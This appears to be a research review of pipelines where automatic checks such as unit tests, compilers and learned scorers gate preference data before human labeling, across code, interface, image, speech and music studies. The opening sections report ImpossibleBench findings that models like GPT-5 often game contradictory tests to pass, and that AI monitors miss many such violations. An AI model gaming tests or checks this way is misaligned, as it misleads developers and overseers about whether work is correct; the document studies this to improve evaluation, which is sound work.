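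*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolated clearer cases of gaming by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, then telling models to follow the task. No correct program could pass, so every pass broke the specification. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects and 54% in another, but only 2.9% in a set of simpler, self-contained problems.

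These rates come from models released in 2025 working on tasks with no honest way to pass, so they don't predict how often current models would do this in ordinary work. But a labeling pipeline creates a similar situation by accident when a test expects the wrong answer, because the automatic check then fails every correct program and passes only programs that violate the task.

GPT-5's rate of gaming the tests fell from 54% to 9% when the researchers let models stop and report a problem to a person. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. A metric-first pipeline normally doesn't offer this option, because a response that reports a faulty test instead of passing it fails the check. Developers could send these reports to a person instead of counting them as failures.

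### People make mistakes too

A developer might accept all this and still trust the check more than a labeler. People often judge inconsistently, as the low agreement among the lecture raters shows, and an attractive output can mislead them about whether it works.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measured both kinds of error on the same material. Four maintainers of open-source software reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without being told who wrote each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them, so a change that one reviewer accepts can easily be rejected by another.

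Even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in human reviewers' decisions, about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests wouldn't have been accepted. Some were false passes with real faults, such as not fixing the problem or breaking other code. Others were only poorly written, which a metric-first pipeline leaves to people to judge anyway. The reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic tests, which may have made them more cautious.

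Human mistakes are also easier to average out than those of an automatic check. If three people each choose correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A unit test gives the same result every time, so rerunning it doesn't correct its errors. Adding labelers doesn't correct a bias they share, such as a liking for long answers.

Human error is a good reason to let a program judge the properties it can measure well, but it doesn't justify leaving the program's decisions unchecked.

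### Auditing a random sample

Developers can estimate how often the metric is wrong by having people check a random sample of the pairs it decided. If 10 of 200 labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, give or take about 3 percentage points. At $5 a judgment, checking 200 pairs costs $1,000, or $3,000 if three people check each pair.

The auditors should judge whether each output meets the requirement, without knowing how the check scored it. Asking them only which output is better would hide many of the check's errors. In the earlier example, 18% of labels mark a winner between two outputs that are equally good or equally bad, and an auditor who has to pick one would agree with about half of those labels by chance. Auditors should also look at some discarded pairs, which may include good outputs that the check wrongly failed.

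OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the tasks and tests in SWE-Bench Pro, not of preference labels. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five software engineers then reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before they saw the automatic analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

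The engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. Such tests produce false passes, so an automatic audit may miss many of the errors that matter most here. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the audit can't show how many faults the filter missed in the other 445.

Estimates of how often tests reject correct work can vary widely with the sample. METR's maintainers reviewed a few AI changes that had failed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, an older set of tasks, and found valid changes among them for only 1 of 27 tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of tasks in the same benchmark that models often failed, in which at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. When strong models keep failing a task, a faulty test becomes a more likely explanation.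 A developer can't infer the error rate among their own metric-decided pairs from either figure.

Roy and colleagues used another kind of sample to audit the AI models that had filtered their images. They chose 900 images, half accepted by the filter and half rejected, and a trained evaluator disagreed with 14.11% of these decisions. Sampling both groups equally ensures enough examples of each, but a developer would have to weight the results by the actual numbers of accepted and rejected outputs to get an overall error rate.

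The main weakness of random audits is that they can miss rare tricks. If a trick appears in 1% of metric-decided pairs, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing it. If it appears in 0.1%, the chance is 82%. By the time a trick is common enough to show up reliably, the model may already have trained on many examples of it, so audits need to continue through every round of labeling. AI monitors can examine far more outputs, but they also miss some tricks. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86% to 89% of the violations on simpler problems and only 42% to 65% on tasks from real software projects.

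### Combining several checks

A developer can also require an output to pass two checks. Suppose each check passes 10% of bad outputs and fails 10% of good ones, and the two checks' errors are independent. Only 1% of bad outputs then pass both checks, but 19% of good ones fail at least one. If one output in ten is good, adding the second check raises the share of metric-decided labels that are correct from 49% to 88%, but it also raises the share of pairs discarded from 67% to 83%.

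The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If 5% of bad outputs pass both checks, instead of 1%, only 63% of the labels are correct. If every bad output that passes one check also passes the other, the second check adds nothing. Roy and colleagues found this kind of overlap in their image test, where metrics built in different ways all performed poorly on unfamiliar subjects. Adding PickScore to a gate that already uses CLIPScore might therefore help very little.

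Combining checks that measure different things makes more sense. Langerman and colleagues found that some of their judges cared more about corners and others more about edges, and they recommend scoring both. People's choices also followed recall (the share of the true corners and edges that a wireframe includes) more closely than precision (the share of its corners and edges that are correct). They still advise against using recall alone. A dense grid of lines would get perfect recall by including every true edge, but nobody could use it, so a score that combines recall with precision is harder to game.

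A check that played no part in the labeling can serve as a warning when another score makes the training look successful. Psychias and Gao trained models with DPO on pairs that an AI judge had ranked or that followed the rules by construction. One model's average score from GPT-5.5 rose from 5.37 to 6.32 out of 10, but its score on a simple program that checks some of the same rules fell from 0.84 to 0.75. Direct comparisons by two AI judges showed no clear winner.

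### Letting annotators overrule the gate

The most direct remedy is to let a person reverse the check's decision. This adds almost no work for pairs that a person already judges. The labeling screen only needs an option to report that one or both outputs should have failed. Without it, the person has to choose a winner even when both outputs are bad. If one output in ten is good, and the check wrongly passes 10% of bad outputs and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, three quarters of the pairs that reach a person contain at least one bad output, and a quarter contain two.

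Metric-decided pairs take more work to correct, because a person must first look at them. In DeepMesh, showing volunteers all 1,528 of these pairs would have added 43% to the number they judged. A compromise that takes less work is to show people only pairs with scores near the threshold, pairs on which two checks disagree, and a random sample of the rest. Mistakes that score far from the threshold and pass both checks, including successful attempts to game the metric, would reach a person only through the random sample.

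Overrides can also bring back the problem the gate was meant to solve, because a labeler may reverse a correct decision when the failing program looks tidier. To prevent this, the developer can ask labelers whether the check made a mistake, instead of which output they like, and require evidence such as an input that crashes the winning program. A second reviewer could confirm each reversal before it enters the training data. If the same fault recurs, the developer should fix the check and rerun it on all the pairs, including those nobody reviewed.

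## What does the evidence from code show?

Code suits an automatic first check because testing it takes little compute. A compiler translates a program into instructions the computer can run, or reports errors if it can't. Unit tests then check whether the program gives the right answers, usually within seconds.

People still have plenty to judge among the programs that pass. One program may be easy to read, while another is tangled and hard to maintain. A website can build without errors and still have an ugly layout or a confusing menu.

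None of the code studies below trains a model on the full metric-first rule, which would combine pairs decided by the metric with pairs decided by people. Some, like Sol-Ver, use only automatic labels. Others collect human choices, but only after removing the code that failed.

### What developers value besides correctness

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared developers' choices with those of 13 automatic judges in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*. They took about 500 comparisons from each of three settings: completions that an editor suggests as the programmer types, chatbot answers, and edits that a programmer requests in words. For each setting, they listed qualities on which the two responses might differ, and a language model scored every pair on each quality. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much weight developers and judges gave each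 quality.

For completions, the judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code logically did its job, and less to whether it was clear and explicit. They also gave clarity less weight than developers did in edits. In chat, developers preferred shorter explanations with more detail specific to their problem, while the judges favored longer explanations.

In one example, a function had to count, for each day, how many previous days in a row had a share price no higher than that day's. One completion set the first day's answer explicitly, and the other left it to the general loop. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges that gave a consistent answer chose the other.

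The best model judge in each setting matched developers only 56% to 68% of the time, even excluding cases in which a judge changed its answer when the two responses swapped places. In a small check with 30 examples per setting, the majority choice of other people matched the developer's 67% to 83% of the time. This supports using people for the second stage, though newer models may do better than those tested, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

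Mittal and colleagues didn't limit the comparisons to working code, so the choices reflect both correctness and taste. Completions are also often fragments of unfinished files with no tests to run, so a gate based on unit tests suits complete programs much better.

### Comparing programs that all pass

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, did separate correctness from other qualities. They started with 4,500 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises that come with tests and human-written solutions. Three large code models wrote 10 more solutions to each problem. The researchers removed every solution that failed any test, which left 120,833, and then built a set of preference pairs for each of six criteria:

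| Criterion | Winner and loser | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Highest and lowest score on the tests | 3,868 |
| Security | Without and with a deliberately added vulnerability | 3,145 |
| Code smells (signs of poor structure or style) | Without and with a smell that the tool Pylint detects | 9,077 |
| Efficiency | Fewest and most processor instructions | 3,358 |
| Complexity | Fewest and most independent paths through the program | 3,392 |
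| Conciseness | Shortest and longest | 3,349 |

Despite the paper's title, no person labeled any of these pairs. For smells, efficiency, complexity and conciseness, both programs in a pair must pass the filter, and a second metric then compares them in place of a human judge. The correctness pairs come from every program that compiled, including those that failed tests, because a pool of fully correct programs would leave nothing to compare.

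Yin and colleagues used the pairs to train six small models in four ways. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a model to imitate the winners and ignores the losers. The second was DPO, and the third was SFT followed by DPO. The fourth, their own Adaptive Preference Optimization (APO), blends the SFT and DPO losses and gives DPO more weight as the model becomes more confident in the winner.

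Each trained model made five attempts at 500 new problems. The table shows the percentage that it solved at least once after training on the correctness pairs:

| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.6 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 9.4 | 14.8 | 11.0 | 14.6 | 11.8 |
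| Magicoder 6.7B | 16.0 | 22.0 | 18.2 | 20.6 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 17.8 | 22.0 | 18.6 | 22.0 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20.8 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 25.8 | 24.8 |

SFT beat DPO on all six models. APO tied with SFT on two and did worse on the other four, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that APO consistently matches or surpasses existing methods.

Yin and colleagues explain DPO's weakness with a small example. A model gives three answers with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, and the only label prefers the first answer to the second. DPO's loss can fall to zero if the second answer's probability falls to zero, even if the first drops to 20% and the third rises to 80%. If the third answer is wrong, the model has become worse even though it fits the label perfectly. SFT avoids this by making the first answer more likely.

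This could also happen with metric-decided pairs in a metric-first pipeline. But the comparison favors SFT, because the winning programs came from human programmers and from models far larger than the ones in training, so the small models were imitating better code than they could write themselves. Imitation might have helped less if both programs in a pair had come from the model in training, as both meshes do in DeepMesh's pipeline.

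Training on the filtered pairs also changed the qualities they targeted. For complexity, Yin and colleagues counted a problem only if the model solved it with a program simpler than the APPS solution. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's score rose from 6.6% to 22.8% with SFT and to 18.6% with DPO. The SFT score exceeds the 20.8% of problems the model could solve at all before training, so SFT on the complexity pairs must have improved correctness too. This is probably because every winner passed the tests, so a model that imitated the winners also imitated correct programs. DPO learns from the contrast between winner and loser, and both programs in these pairs were correct.

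Yin and colleagues expected SFT followed by DPO to work best for efficiency, complexity and conciseness, where nobody can verify that a solution is the best possible. The evidence is mixed. On efficiency, the combination beat SFT alone for four of the six models, but only by one or two problems out of 500. On complexity, SFT alone did better for five of the six. APO did better on these three criteria than on correctness, beating SFT followed by DPO in 14 of 18 comparisons.

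### Websites that both build

Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, used real human choices. Their data come from Code Arena, a service where a user describes a website, two unnamed AI models each build one, and the user votes for a favorite. The October 2026 paper includes 6,858 comparisons from July of that year. The researchers kept a comparison only if it met all of these conditions:

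- Both websites used React, a common library for building web pages.
- Both built successfully.
- Their code differed by at least 5% of its characters.
- The user spent between one and 10 minutes trying them.
- The user picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

This is a filter rule in which the automatic check is a successful build and a person chooses every winner. Because only sites that build are compared, a model cannot learn from the data that a working site is better than a broken one.

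They had to deal with this gap when they trained a website generator with reinforcement learning. Their reward model had learned from 20,160 earlier comparisons, also without failures, so it had no experience of scoring a broken site. They added fixed rewards by hand:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model submits no site | −5 |
| The site doesn't build | −4.5 |
| The browser environment crashes | −4 |
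| The site builds but doesn't display | −3.5 |
| The site works | The reward model's score |

This has the same purpose as the bonus M in M × pass + h, but the developers chose its size instead of learning it from labels. It keeps working sites above broken ones only if the reward model never scores a working site below −3.5.

Chi and colleagues trained the generator twice, each time with a different reward model. One model scored the code, and the other scored a recording of a program clicking around the site at random. Both runs used the same hand-set rewards, but 18.7% of the sites failed to build after training with the code-based model, compared with 11.5% after training with the recording-based one. The generator trained with recordings also wrote 35.7% less code, which may have left less room for errors. They didn't train a version without the hand-set rewards, so the experiment doesn't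 show how much those rewards helped. An automatic judge, not a person, compared the finished sites, and only those that built and displayed.

A successful build is also a weak test. In a second dataset, Chi and colleagues turned users' complaints about AI-written games into 412 requirements, such as the player being able to stand on a platform. Human reviewers confirmed that 323 of these were broken and 89 worked. An AI agent that only read the code recognized 63.0% of the broken requirements, while one that also played the game recognized 71.1%. Both recognized more than 90% of the working ones. An agent that plays the game could be a stricter gate than a successful build, but it would still miss over a quarter of these faults.

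This dataset would be the easiest of those here to convert to the full rule. The researchers could restore the pairs in which only one site built successfully and label that site the winner, without collecting new human judgments.

### App screens and the compiler

In *UICoder*, Wu, Schoop and colleagues (2024) kept the failures in their preference data but used no human labels. UICoder writes code for app screens in SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for user interfaces. The language model they started from had been trained on almost no SwiftUI, and only 3% of its programs compiled. They had it write programs in large batches, kept the compiled programs whose screenshots best matched the description, and trained the model on them. After four rounds, 79% of its programs compiled.

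The matching score came from CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore. CLIP sometimes gave a high score to a screen that merely displayed the words of the prompt, so Wu and colleagues averaged the CLIP score with a second score based on comparing the screen with a real screenshot.

For preference training, the model wrote 10 programs for each description. A program that compiled always beat one that didn't. Programs that compiled were ranked by CLIP, and the rest by the share of lines without errors. This order is lexicographic and discards no pairs, because it also compares failed programs with each other, which DeepMesh does not.

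The extra labels didn't clearly help. After DPO on these pairs, 75% of programs compiled, compared with 79% after another round of the earlier filtering and 82% after training on only the best program for each description. Wu and colleagues report that ranking the failures by error-free lines lowered the DPO model's compilation rate. They also mention that poor training settings, or the lower numerical precision needed to fit DPO into memory, may have hurt its performance. The test set had 200 descriptions, so the gap between 75% and 79% is eight programs and could be due to chance. Still, these results give developers no reason to prefer ranking failures over discarding them.

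They also noticed that the compiler's pass-or-fail result treats a program with one error the same as a program with 50, and that it can reward the model for avoiding errors by writing very simple screens.

#### A gate in the evaluation

UICoder's evaluation used the full rule, though nobody used the labels for training. Six members of the research team compared screenshots from 12 models. If only one program compiled, it won automatically, and if neither did, the result was a tie. The raters judged the pairs in which both compiled. The team recorded about 3,000 comparisons, including the automatic ones.

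This evaluation shows how much a gate can affect a ranking. GPT-3.5's rating implies that it would beat GPT-4 in 55% of their comparisons, but 88% of its programs compiled, compared with 81% of GPT-4's. If the two models' failures were independent, GPT-3.5 would score about 53.5% even if raters had no preference between working screens. Most of its lead could therefore have come from the compiler. Wu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 failed more often because it attempted longer and more complex programs.

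A developer who wants to know which model makes better-looking screens should separately report the comparisons that people decided. A single rating is more useful to someone who wants a working screen on the first attempt.

### Designers' feedback after an automatic filter

Several of the same researchers later collected human feedback in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025). A code model wrote 32 web pages for each of about 200 descriptions. UIClip, an automatic scorer of interface designs, selected the best eight of each 32, and 21 professional designers saw only those. Like PostMesh's, this gate was relative and always passed a quarter of the pages.

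The designers gave feedback by ranking two pages, commenting on one, drawing boxes on a screenshot with notes attached (what the paper calls sketching), or revising the page themselves in design software. After a comment or a sketch, a language model edited the page to follow the advice. The edited or revised page then became the winner and the original the loser.

Six researchers later looked at samples of these pairs without knowing the labels and chose the better design:

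| Feedback | Designs with feedback | Researchers agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% |
| Revisions | 64 | 76.1% |

The researchers agreed with the designers' rankings no more often than chance. Wu and colleagues expected low agreement because the scorer had already removed pages with obvious flaws, leaving comparisons that were harder to judge. Agreement can be low for the same reason in any pipeline that shows people only the outputs that pass.

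Agreement may be higher on revisions because designers were trying to improve the page, so the revised version was likely to be better. Two pages that a model wrote separately may be equally good. The higher agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that designers judge more reliably when they edit.

The filter also left the researchers with too few bad examples. A reward model has to score poor pages as well as good ones, so they added pairs from all 32 candidates and used UIClip's score to decide the winner. Of the training sets here, this mixture of automatic and human labels is the closest to the full rule, except that UIClip could also choose between two pages that had both passed or both failed.

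The same six researchers then compared pages from six versions of the code model, without knowing which version had made each page. The version with sketches did best. The version with revisions and the one trained with UIClip alone also beat the original model. The version with rankings came last, behind the original, although it had almost six times as many human labels as the sketch version. The researchers made only 405 comparisons, or about 27 for each pair of versions, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

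In a second test, a newer model trained with the sketch feedback beat GPT-5. A small amount of human feedback can therefore add something that an automatic scorer misses, but asking people to pick between two passing designs may be a poor way to collect it. A developer could run the agreement test on a few dozen pairs decided by people before paying for thousands.

### How good are the tests?

In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Nechnech, Kim and colleagues measured how well automatically written tests catch mistakes. A language model split correct solutions to programming problems into functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job, and wrote tests for each function. The researchers kept a test only if the correct function passed it and its result depended on what the function returned.

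Of the 14,064 functions that could be tested, 83.2% ended up with at least one valid test, and those had about 5.5 each on average. A faulty function might also pass tests that a correct one passes, so Nechnech and colleagues used mutation testing as well. This method makes a small change to a correct function, such as turning "less than" into "greater than", and runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. If any test fails, the mutant counts as killed. The tests killed 25,880 of 27,958 mutants (92.6%).

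That rate covers only functions with tests. If a developer let every untested function pass, the checks would catch about 77% of such faults (0.832 × 0.926), assuming that untested functions are about as easy to break. Mutation testing also uses artificial mistakes, and a model's real mistakes may be harder to catch than a reversed comparison. But some mutants may behave exactly like the original, in which case they are not faults.

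In one of the study's examples, a weak test let a faulty function pass. The function had to decide whether a collection of left and right shoes could form complete pairs. The model's version checked the wrong property of the sizes, but the only remaining test used an empty collection.

#### When no test exists

If a function has no valid test, Nechnech and colleagues don't label it as a pass or a failure. Training skips that function but still uses the whole program's test result. If fewer than two functions in a program have tests, training uses only the whole-program result.

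A metric-first pipeline needs a similar third outcome, so that an untested program neither wins nor loses automatically. The developer could have a person judge these pairs or leave them out.

#### Training on function-level results

Nechnech and colleagues used the test results, without any human labels, to train models with a variant of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single outputs labeled good or bad instead of from comparisons between two. On BigCodeBench Hard, a set of 148 difficult programming tasks, a model trained only on whole-program results solved 11.5%, and one that also learned from the function tests solved 12.8%. They report this as a relative gain of 11.3%, but it is only two more tasks. The gain persisted when they repeated the training with three random seeds; the averages were 11.3% and 12.8%.

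Some of the useful labels came from programs that passed the original tests but contained a function that failed its own tests. In one such program, a scheduling function left out part of a calculation, and none of the original tests exposed the error. When the researchers ignored disagreements between the two sets of tests during training, the score on BigCodeBench Hard fell back to 11.5%.

They also checked whether the function tests found the faults that made programs fail. Substituting correct versions of the functions that failed their tests repaired 74.9% of the failed programs. Replacing the same number of functions at random repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2%.

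Finally, they replaced the test results with an AI model's predictions of whether each function would pass. The model, GPT-5.4 mini, read each function together with its tests. It correctly identified 94.1% of the functions that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed, so as a gate it would have rejected almost half of the functions that passed. Training on its labels lowered the BigCodeBench Hard score from 12.8% to about 9.5%, which was worse than using no function labels.

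## What does the evidence from images, speech and music show?

None of the ten image, speech and music projects below trained a model on the full metric-first rule, and neither did any of the code studies. Images, speech and music still seem well suited to a metric-first pipeline, because a program can count the garbled words in a synthetic voice or check whether a picture contains the three apples specified in its prompt, and people can judge the rest.

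In two of these papers, people chose the preferred image, comparing images for the same prompt in *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) and crops of the same photograph in *CropReward* (Sheng, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

In the other eight papers, programs labeled the pairs. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (Alibaba's Ovis Team, 2025) and *OSPO* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained image generators, and *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained generators of both images and video. For speech, *EMPDPO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) taught a text-to-speech model to stress a chosen word, and *MimicLM* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that repeats a recording in someone else's voice. For music, *LeVo* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) built a song generator, while *MR-FLOWDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*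 (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) worked on generating music from text descriptions.

| Source | Output | What the automatic check does | Who or what picks the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Images | Nothing | 9 to 19 people |
| Sheng and colleagues | Photo crops | Sets how many people judge the pair | At least two people |
| Ovis Team | Images | Filters most of the pool that supplies one candidate | Several scorers, some trained on human choices |
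| Chen and colleagues | Speech | Sets limits that both outputs must meet | An emphasis detector |
| Oh and colleagues | Images | Drops pairs with a poor winner or a faultless loser | The way the pair was made |
| Xu and colleagues | Images, video | Requires the winner to be at least as good on every dimension | A scorer trained on human answers |
| Feng and colleagues | Speech | Requires the winner to do better on every metric, and limits word errors | Three metrics |
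| Ziv and colleagues | Music | Requires the winner to lead on every metric | Three metrics |
| Lei and colleagues | Songs | Requires a large enough gap | A different scorer for each criterion, one of them trained on human rankings |
| Wang and colleagues | Music | Drops pairs with too small a gap | One metric or an AI judge |

### Pairs that people judge

Ma and colleagues collected human judgments first, then filtered the pairs. For most of their dataset, 9 to 19 people compared each pair. To qualify, each person had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. They then trained their scorer, HPSv3, only on pairs where agreement among the judges gave more than 95% confidence in the winner. They added choices that users of the image generator Midjourney had already made, for a total of 1.17 million comparisons.

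This method collects at least nine judgments even on pairs it later drops. It removes the close calls, so HPSv3 was trained mostly on pairs with clear differences. To allow for uncertainty, HPSv3 predicts a bell curve of possible rewards for each image instead of a single number, then averages the Bradley-Terry formula over both images' curves. The wider the curves, the closer the predicted chance of winning is to 50%.

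Sheng and colleagues used automatic judgments to save labor, but never to decide a pair. Fourteen AI systems cropped each of 1,019 photographs. With the original included, each photograph had 15 versions and 105 possible pairs, for a total of 106,995. Five AI models then voted on every pair, choosing one version or calling a tie. Their votes determined how many people would look at it:

| How the five models voted | People assigned |
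|---|---|
| All five agreed | 2 |
| Four agreed, or three agreed and the other two split | 4 |
| Three against two, or two, two and one | 6 |

The people didn't see the models' votes. If they disagreed with each other, another person reviewed the pair, and the majority decided.

Suppose all five models agree on 60% of pairs, which get two people each, while 25% of pairs need four people and 15% need six. The average is then 3.1 people per pair, about half as many as assigning six to every pair. A metric-first pipeline would need even fewer because it would assign nobody to the unanimous pairs, but any error shared by all five models would then enter the training data unchecked.

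### When a scorer replaces people

Once a scorer has learned from human choices, developers can use it to label new pairs at little cost. The Ovis Team did this with HPSv3 while training Ovis-Image, a generator designed to put legible text in pictures such as posters. About 90% of their starting pool came from images that HPSv3 and other scorers had filtered, removing any that were unattractive or didn't fit their prompts. The rest came from an in-house collection of design work. Each preference pair had one image from the pool and one that the model generated for the same prompt. Several scorers rated both, and the image with the better combined score became the preferred one.

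This gate applies to only one image in each pair. Most of the pool images had already scored well with similar scorers, so they probably won most of the comparisons. If so, the labels mainly trained the model to prefer the pool's images to its own. The team calls its preference data a mixture of human and model-generated data, but it describes using only scorers to pick the winner of each pair. People influenced those choices only indirectly, through the human judgments used to train scorers such as HPSv3.

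A scorer trained on human choices can still be a poor judge of a different question. Sheng and colleagues tested how often various scorers predicted people's verdicts on pairs of crops, including ties:

| Scorer | General photos | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 55.5% | 58.6% |
| Average overlap with three experts' crops | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| CropReward, trained on choices between crops | 76.1% | 77.7% |

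HPSv3 did much worse than a simple geometric measure. One likely reason is that HPSv3 rates a crop without the original photo, so it has no information about what the crop removed. The geometric measure is impractical for labeling large numbers of new images because experts must crop every photo first.

CropReward itself later replaced people. Sheng and colleagues used it to choose the best of eight crops for each of 517,889 photos, kept the top 60%, and trained a cropping model on them. They then improved that model with reinforcement learning, using this reward:

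- invalid answer: 0
- valid crop: sigmoid(CropReward score) + 0.05

The sigmoid is always above zero, so every valid crop scores higher than every invalid answer. This gives the same strict order as M × pass + h without needing a large bonus for passing, because an invalid answer gets no credit for quality.

### Limits that both outputs must meet

Chen and colleagues wanted users to be able to mark which word a text-to-speech model should stress, since moving the stress slightly changes the meaning of a sentence such as "She called today." They fine-tuned a model on recordings in which an automatic detector had marked the stressed words, then generated five readings of each marked sentence. They used the detector to rank the readings by how much more stress the marked word received than it did in unmarked readings, with extra credit if the other words stayed less prominent. They labeled the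 best reading the winner and the worst the loser.

A pair entered the training data only if both readings met all of these limits:

- A speech recognizer got no more than 20% of the characters wrong.
- A program that predicts listeners' ratings of sound quality gave it at least 2.0 out of 5.
- The voice had a similarity of at least 0.15 to the reference speaker's.
- No more than 0.1% of the audio was clipped, meaning cut off because it was too loud.

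The winner also had to show a minimum increase in stress. This is a filter rule in which an automatic metric, instead of a person, determines the winner. It produced 5,171 pairs in six languages.

People judged only the finished models. The researchers recruited 364 native speakers, who rated the strength of the stress and the naturalness of the speech from 1 to 5:

| Version | Stress on the marked word | Naturalness | Another word sounded stressed |
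|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no marking | 2.73 | 3.45 | 42% |
| Fine-tuned | 3.15 | 3.52 | 34% |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 3.56 | 3.47 | 32% |

This is better evidence than most of these projects offer, because listeners rated the model both before and after preference training. The stress became clearly stronger, and naturalness changed little. Chen and colleagues didn't train a version without the limits, so the result doesn't show how much the filter contributed. The filter may have removed only the worst failures, since the fine-tuned model's speech already averaged under 1% character errors and a predicted quality of 4.42, far better than the limits required.

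Loose limits also allow gradual damage. DPO alone made the model unstable, and its speech eventually became unintelligible, so the researchers added ordinary training on other recordings to stabilize it. When they used the winning readings instead of real speech for this added training, the detector measured the same gain in stress. But the speech was 5.7 decibels louder than before DPO, and predicted quality fell from 4.42 to 3.74, still well above the limit of 2.0.

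The instability also occurs outside speech. The Ovis Team found that plain DPO often led to noisy images, and reduced the influence of the losing image whenever it conflicted with learning from the winner. Oh and colleagues added a loss that trains the model to imitate the winner. All three fixes address the weakness in DPO noted earlier, that the model can widen the gap between winner and loser while getting worse at producing both.

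### Checking that the loser has a fault

Oh and colleagues used a filter for a different purpose. They had noticed that when a model picks the best and worst of several images for one prompt, both often match the prompt equally well or badly. Their method, OSPO, avoids this by creating pairs that differ in how well they match the prompt.

Suppose the prompt asks for a red apple on a blue plate. The model changes one detail, for example making the apple green, and adds the same background description to both versions. It then generates an image from each. The image from the original red-apple version is the intended winner.

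The same model then checks the images by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the apple is red. Each answer's score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", so it ranges from −1 to 1. OSPO drops a pair if the winner's average score is below 0.6, or if the loser has a positive score on every question. It makes three pairs for each prompt and keeps the remaining pair whose winner scores highest.

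These conditions don't require the winner to outscore the loser. On a prompt with five questions, a winner that scores 0.9 on four and −0.4 on the fifth averages 0.64, so it stays. A loser that scores 0.95 on four and −0.1 on the fifth averages 0.74, but it also stays because it failed one question. The filter therefore relies on the changed prompt to make the intended winner better.

No person labels anything in OSPO. The model writes the prompts, makes the images and grades them, so it can't filter out mistakes that it can't detect. OSPO did better than earlier self-training methods on T2I-CompBench++, a test of how well images match detailed prompts. But it also changed the prompts, the way of making pairs and the training loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filter helped.

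### Winners that are better on every metric

Mesh-RFT keeps a pair of outputs only when one wins on every metric. A developer who doesn't know which metric should come first can do the same.

Feng and colleagues applied this rule to voice imitation. Their model produced eight versions of each of 150,000 inputs, and programs measured the word error rate and two kinds of similarity to the target voice. In the first round of DPO, the winner's word error rate had to be at least five percentage points lower than the loser's, and its similarity scores at least 0.01 higher. The second round removed the five-point minimum and raised the required similarity lead to 0.02. Both rounds capped the word error rate at 30% for winners and 60% for losers.

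On a standard English test, the word error rate fell from 12.8% to 8.25% after DPO, and similarity to the target speaker rose from 0.571 to 0.601. A separate program's estimate of naturalness, which wasn't used in the labeling, fell from 3.31 to 3.22.

Ten trained listeners compared the finished model with two competitors, but not with the version before DPO, so their ratings provide little evidence about the effect of the preference training. They do show that one automatic metric failed to reflect a difference listeners heard. The model and a competitor called Vevo scored almost the same on the automatic measure of emotional similarity (0.925 and 0.926), but listeners rated the model clearly lower (3.94 against 4.23 out of 5).

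To test the rule itself, Xu and colleagues first paid annotators to answer yes-or-no questions about 48,000 images and 33,000 videos. They then trained a model, VisionReward, to answer the same questions, and used human choices between outputs to set the weight of each answer. The model could score an image on five dimensions or a video on nine, replacing human labelers.

One study compared two ways of choosing about 5,000 pairs to train a video generator. Ordinary DPO used pairs with a large gap in total score. In 1,456 of its 5,270 pairs, or 28%, the winner was worse than the loser on at least one dimension. The stricter method excluded such pairs and accepted a smaller gap in total score to get enough pairs.

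| VisionReward score | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Winner at least as good on every dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 1.733 | 1.697 | 1.766 |
| Quality | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.688 |
| Movement | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Total | 4.303 | 4.515 | 4.573 |

The stricter rule raised the total more and prevented the drop in prompt matching. Movement still fell, even though no winner had scored lower on movement than its loser. The rule allows ties, so many pairs may have taught the model nothing about movement, and a nearly still video can score well on other dimensions such as stability. VisionReward both chose the pairs and graded the results, so people need to confirm the small gain in the total.

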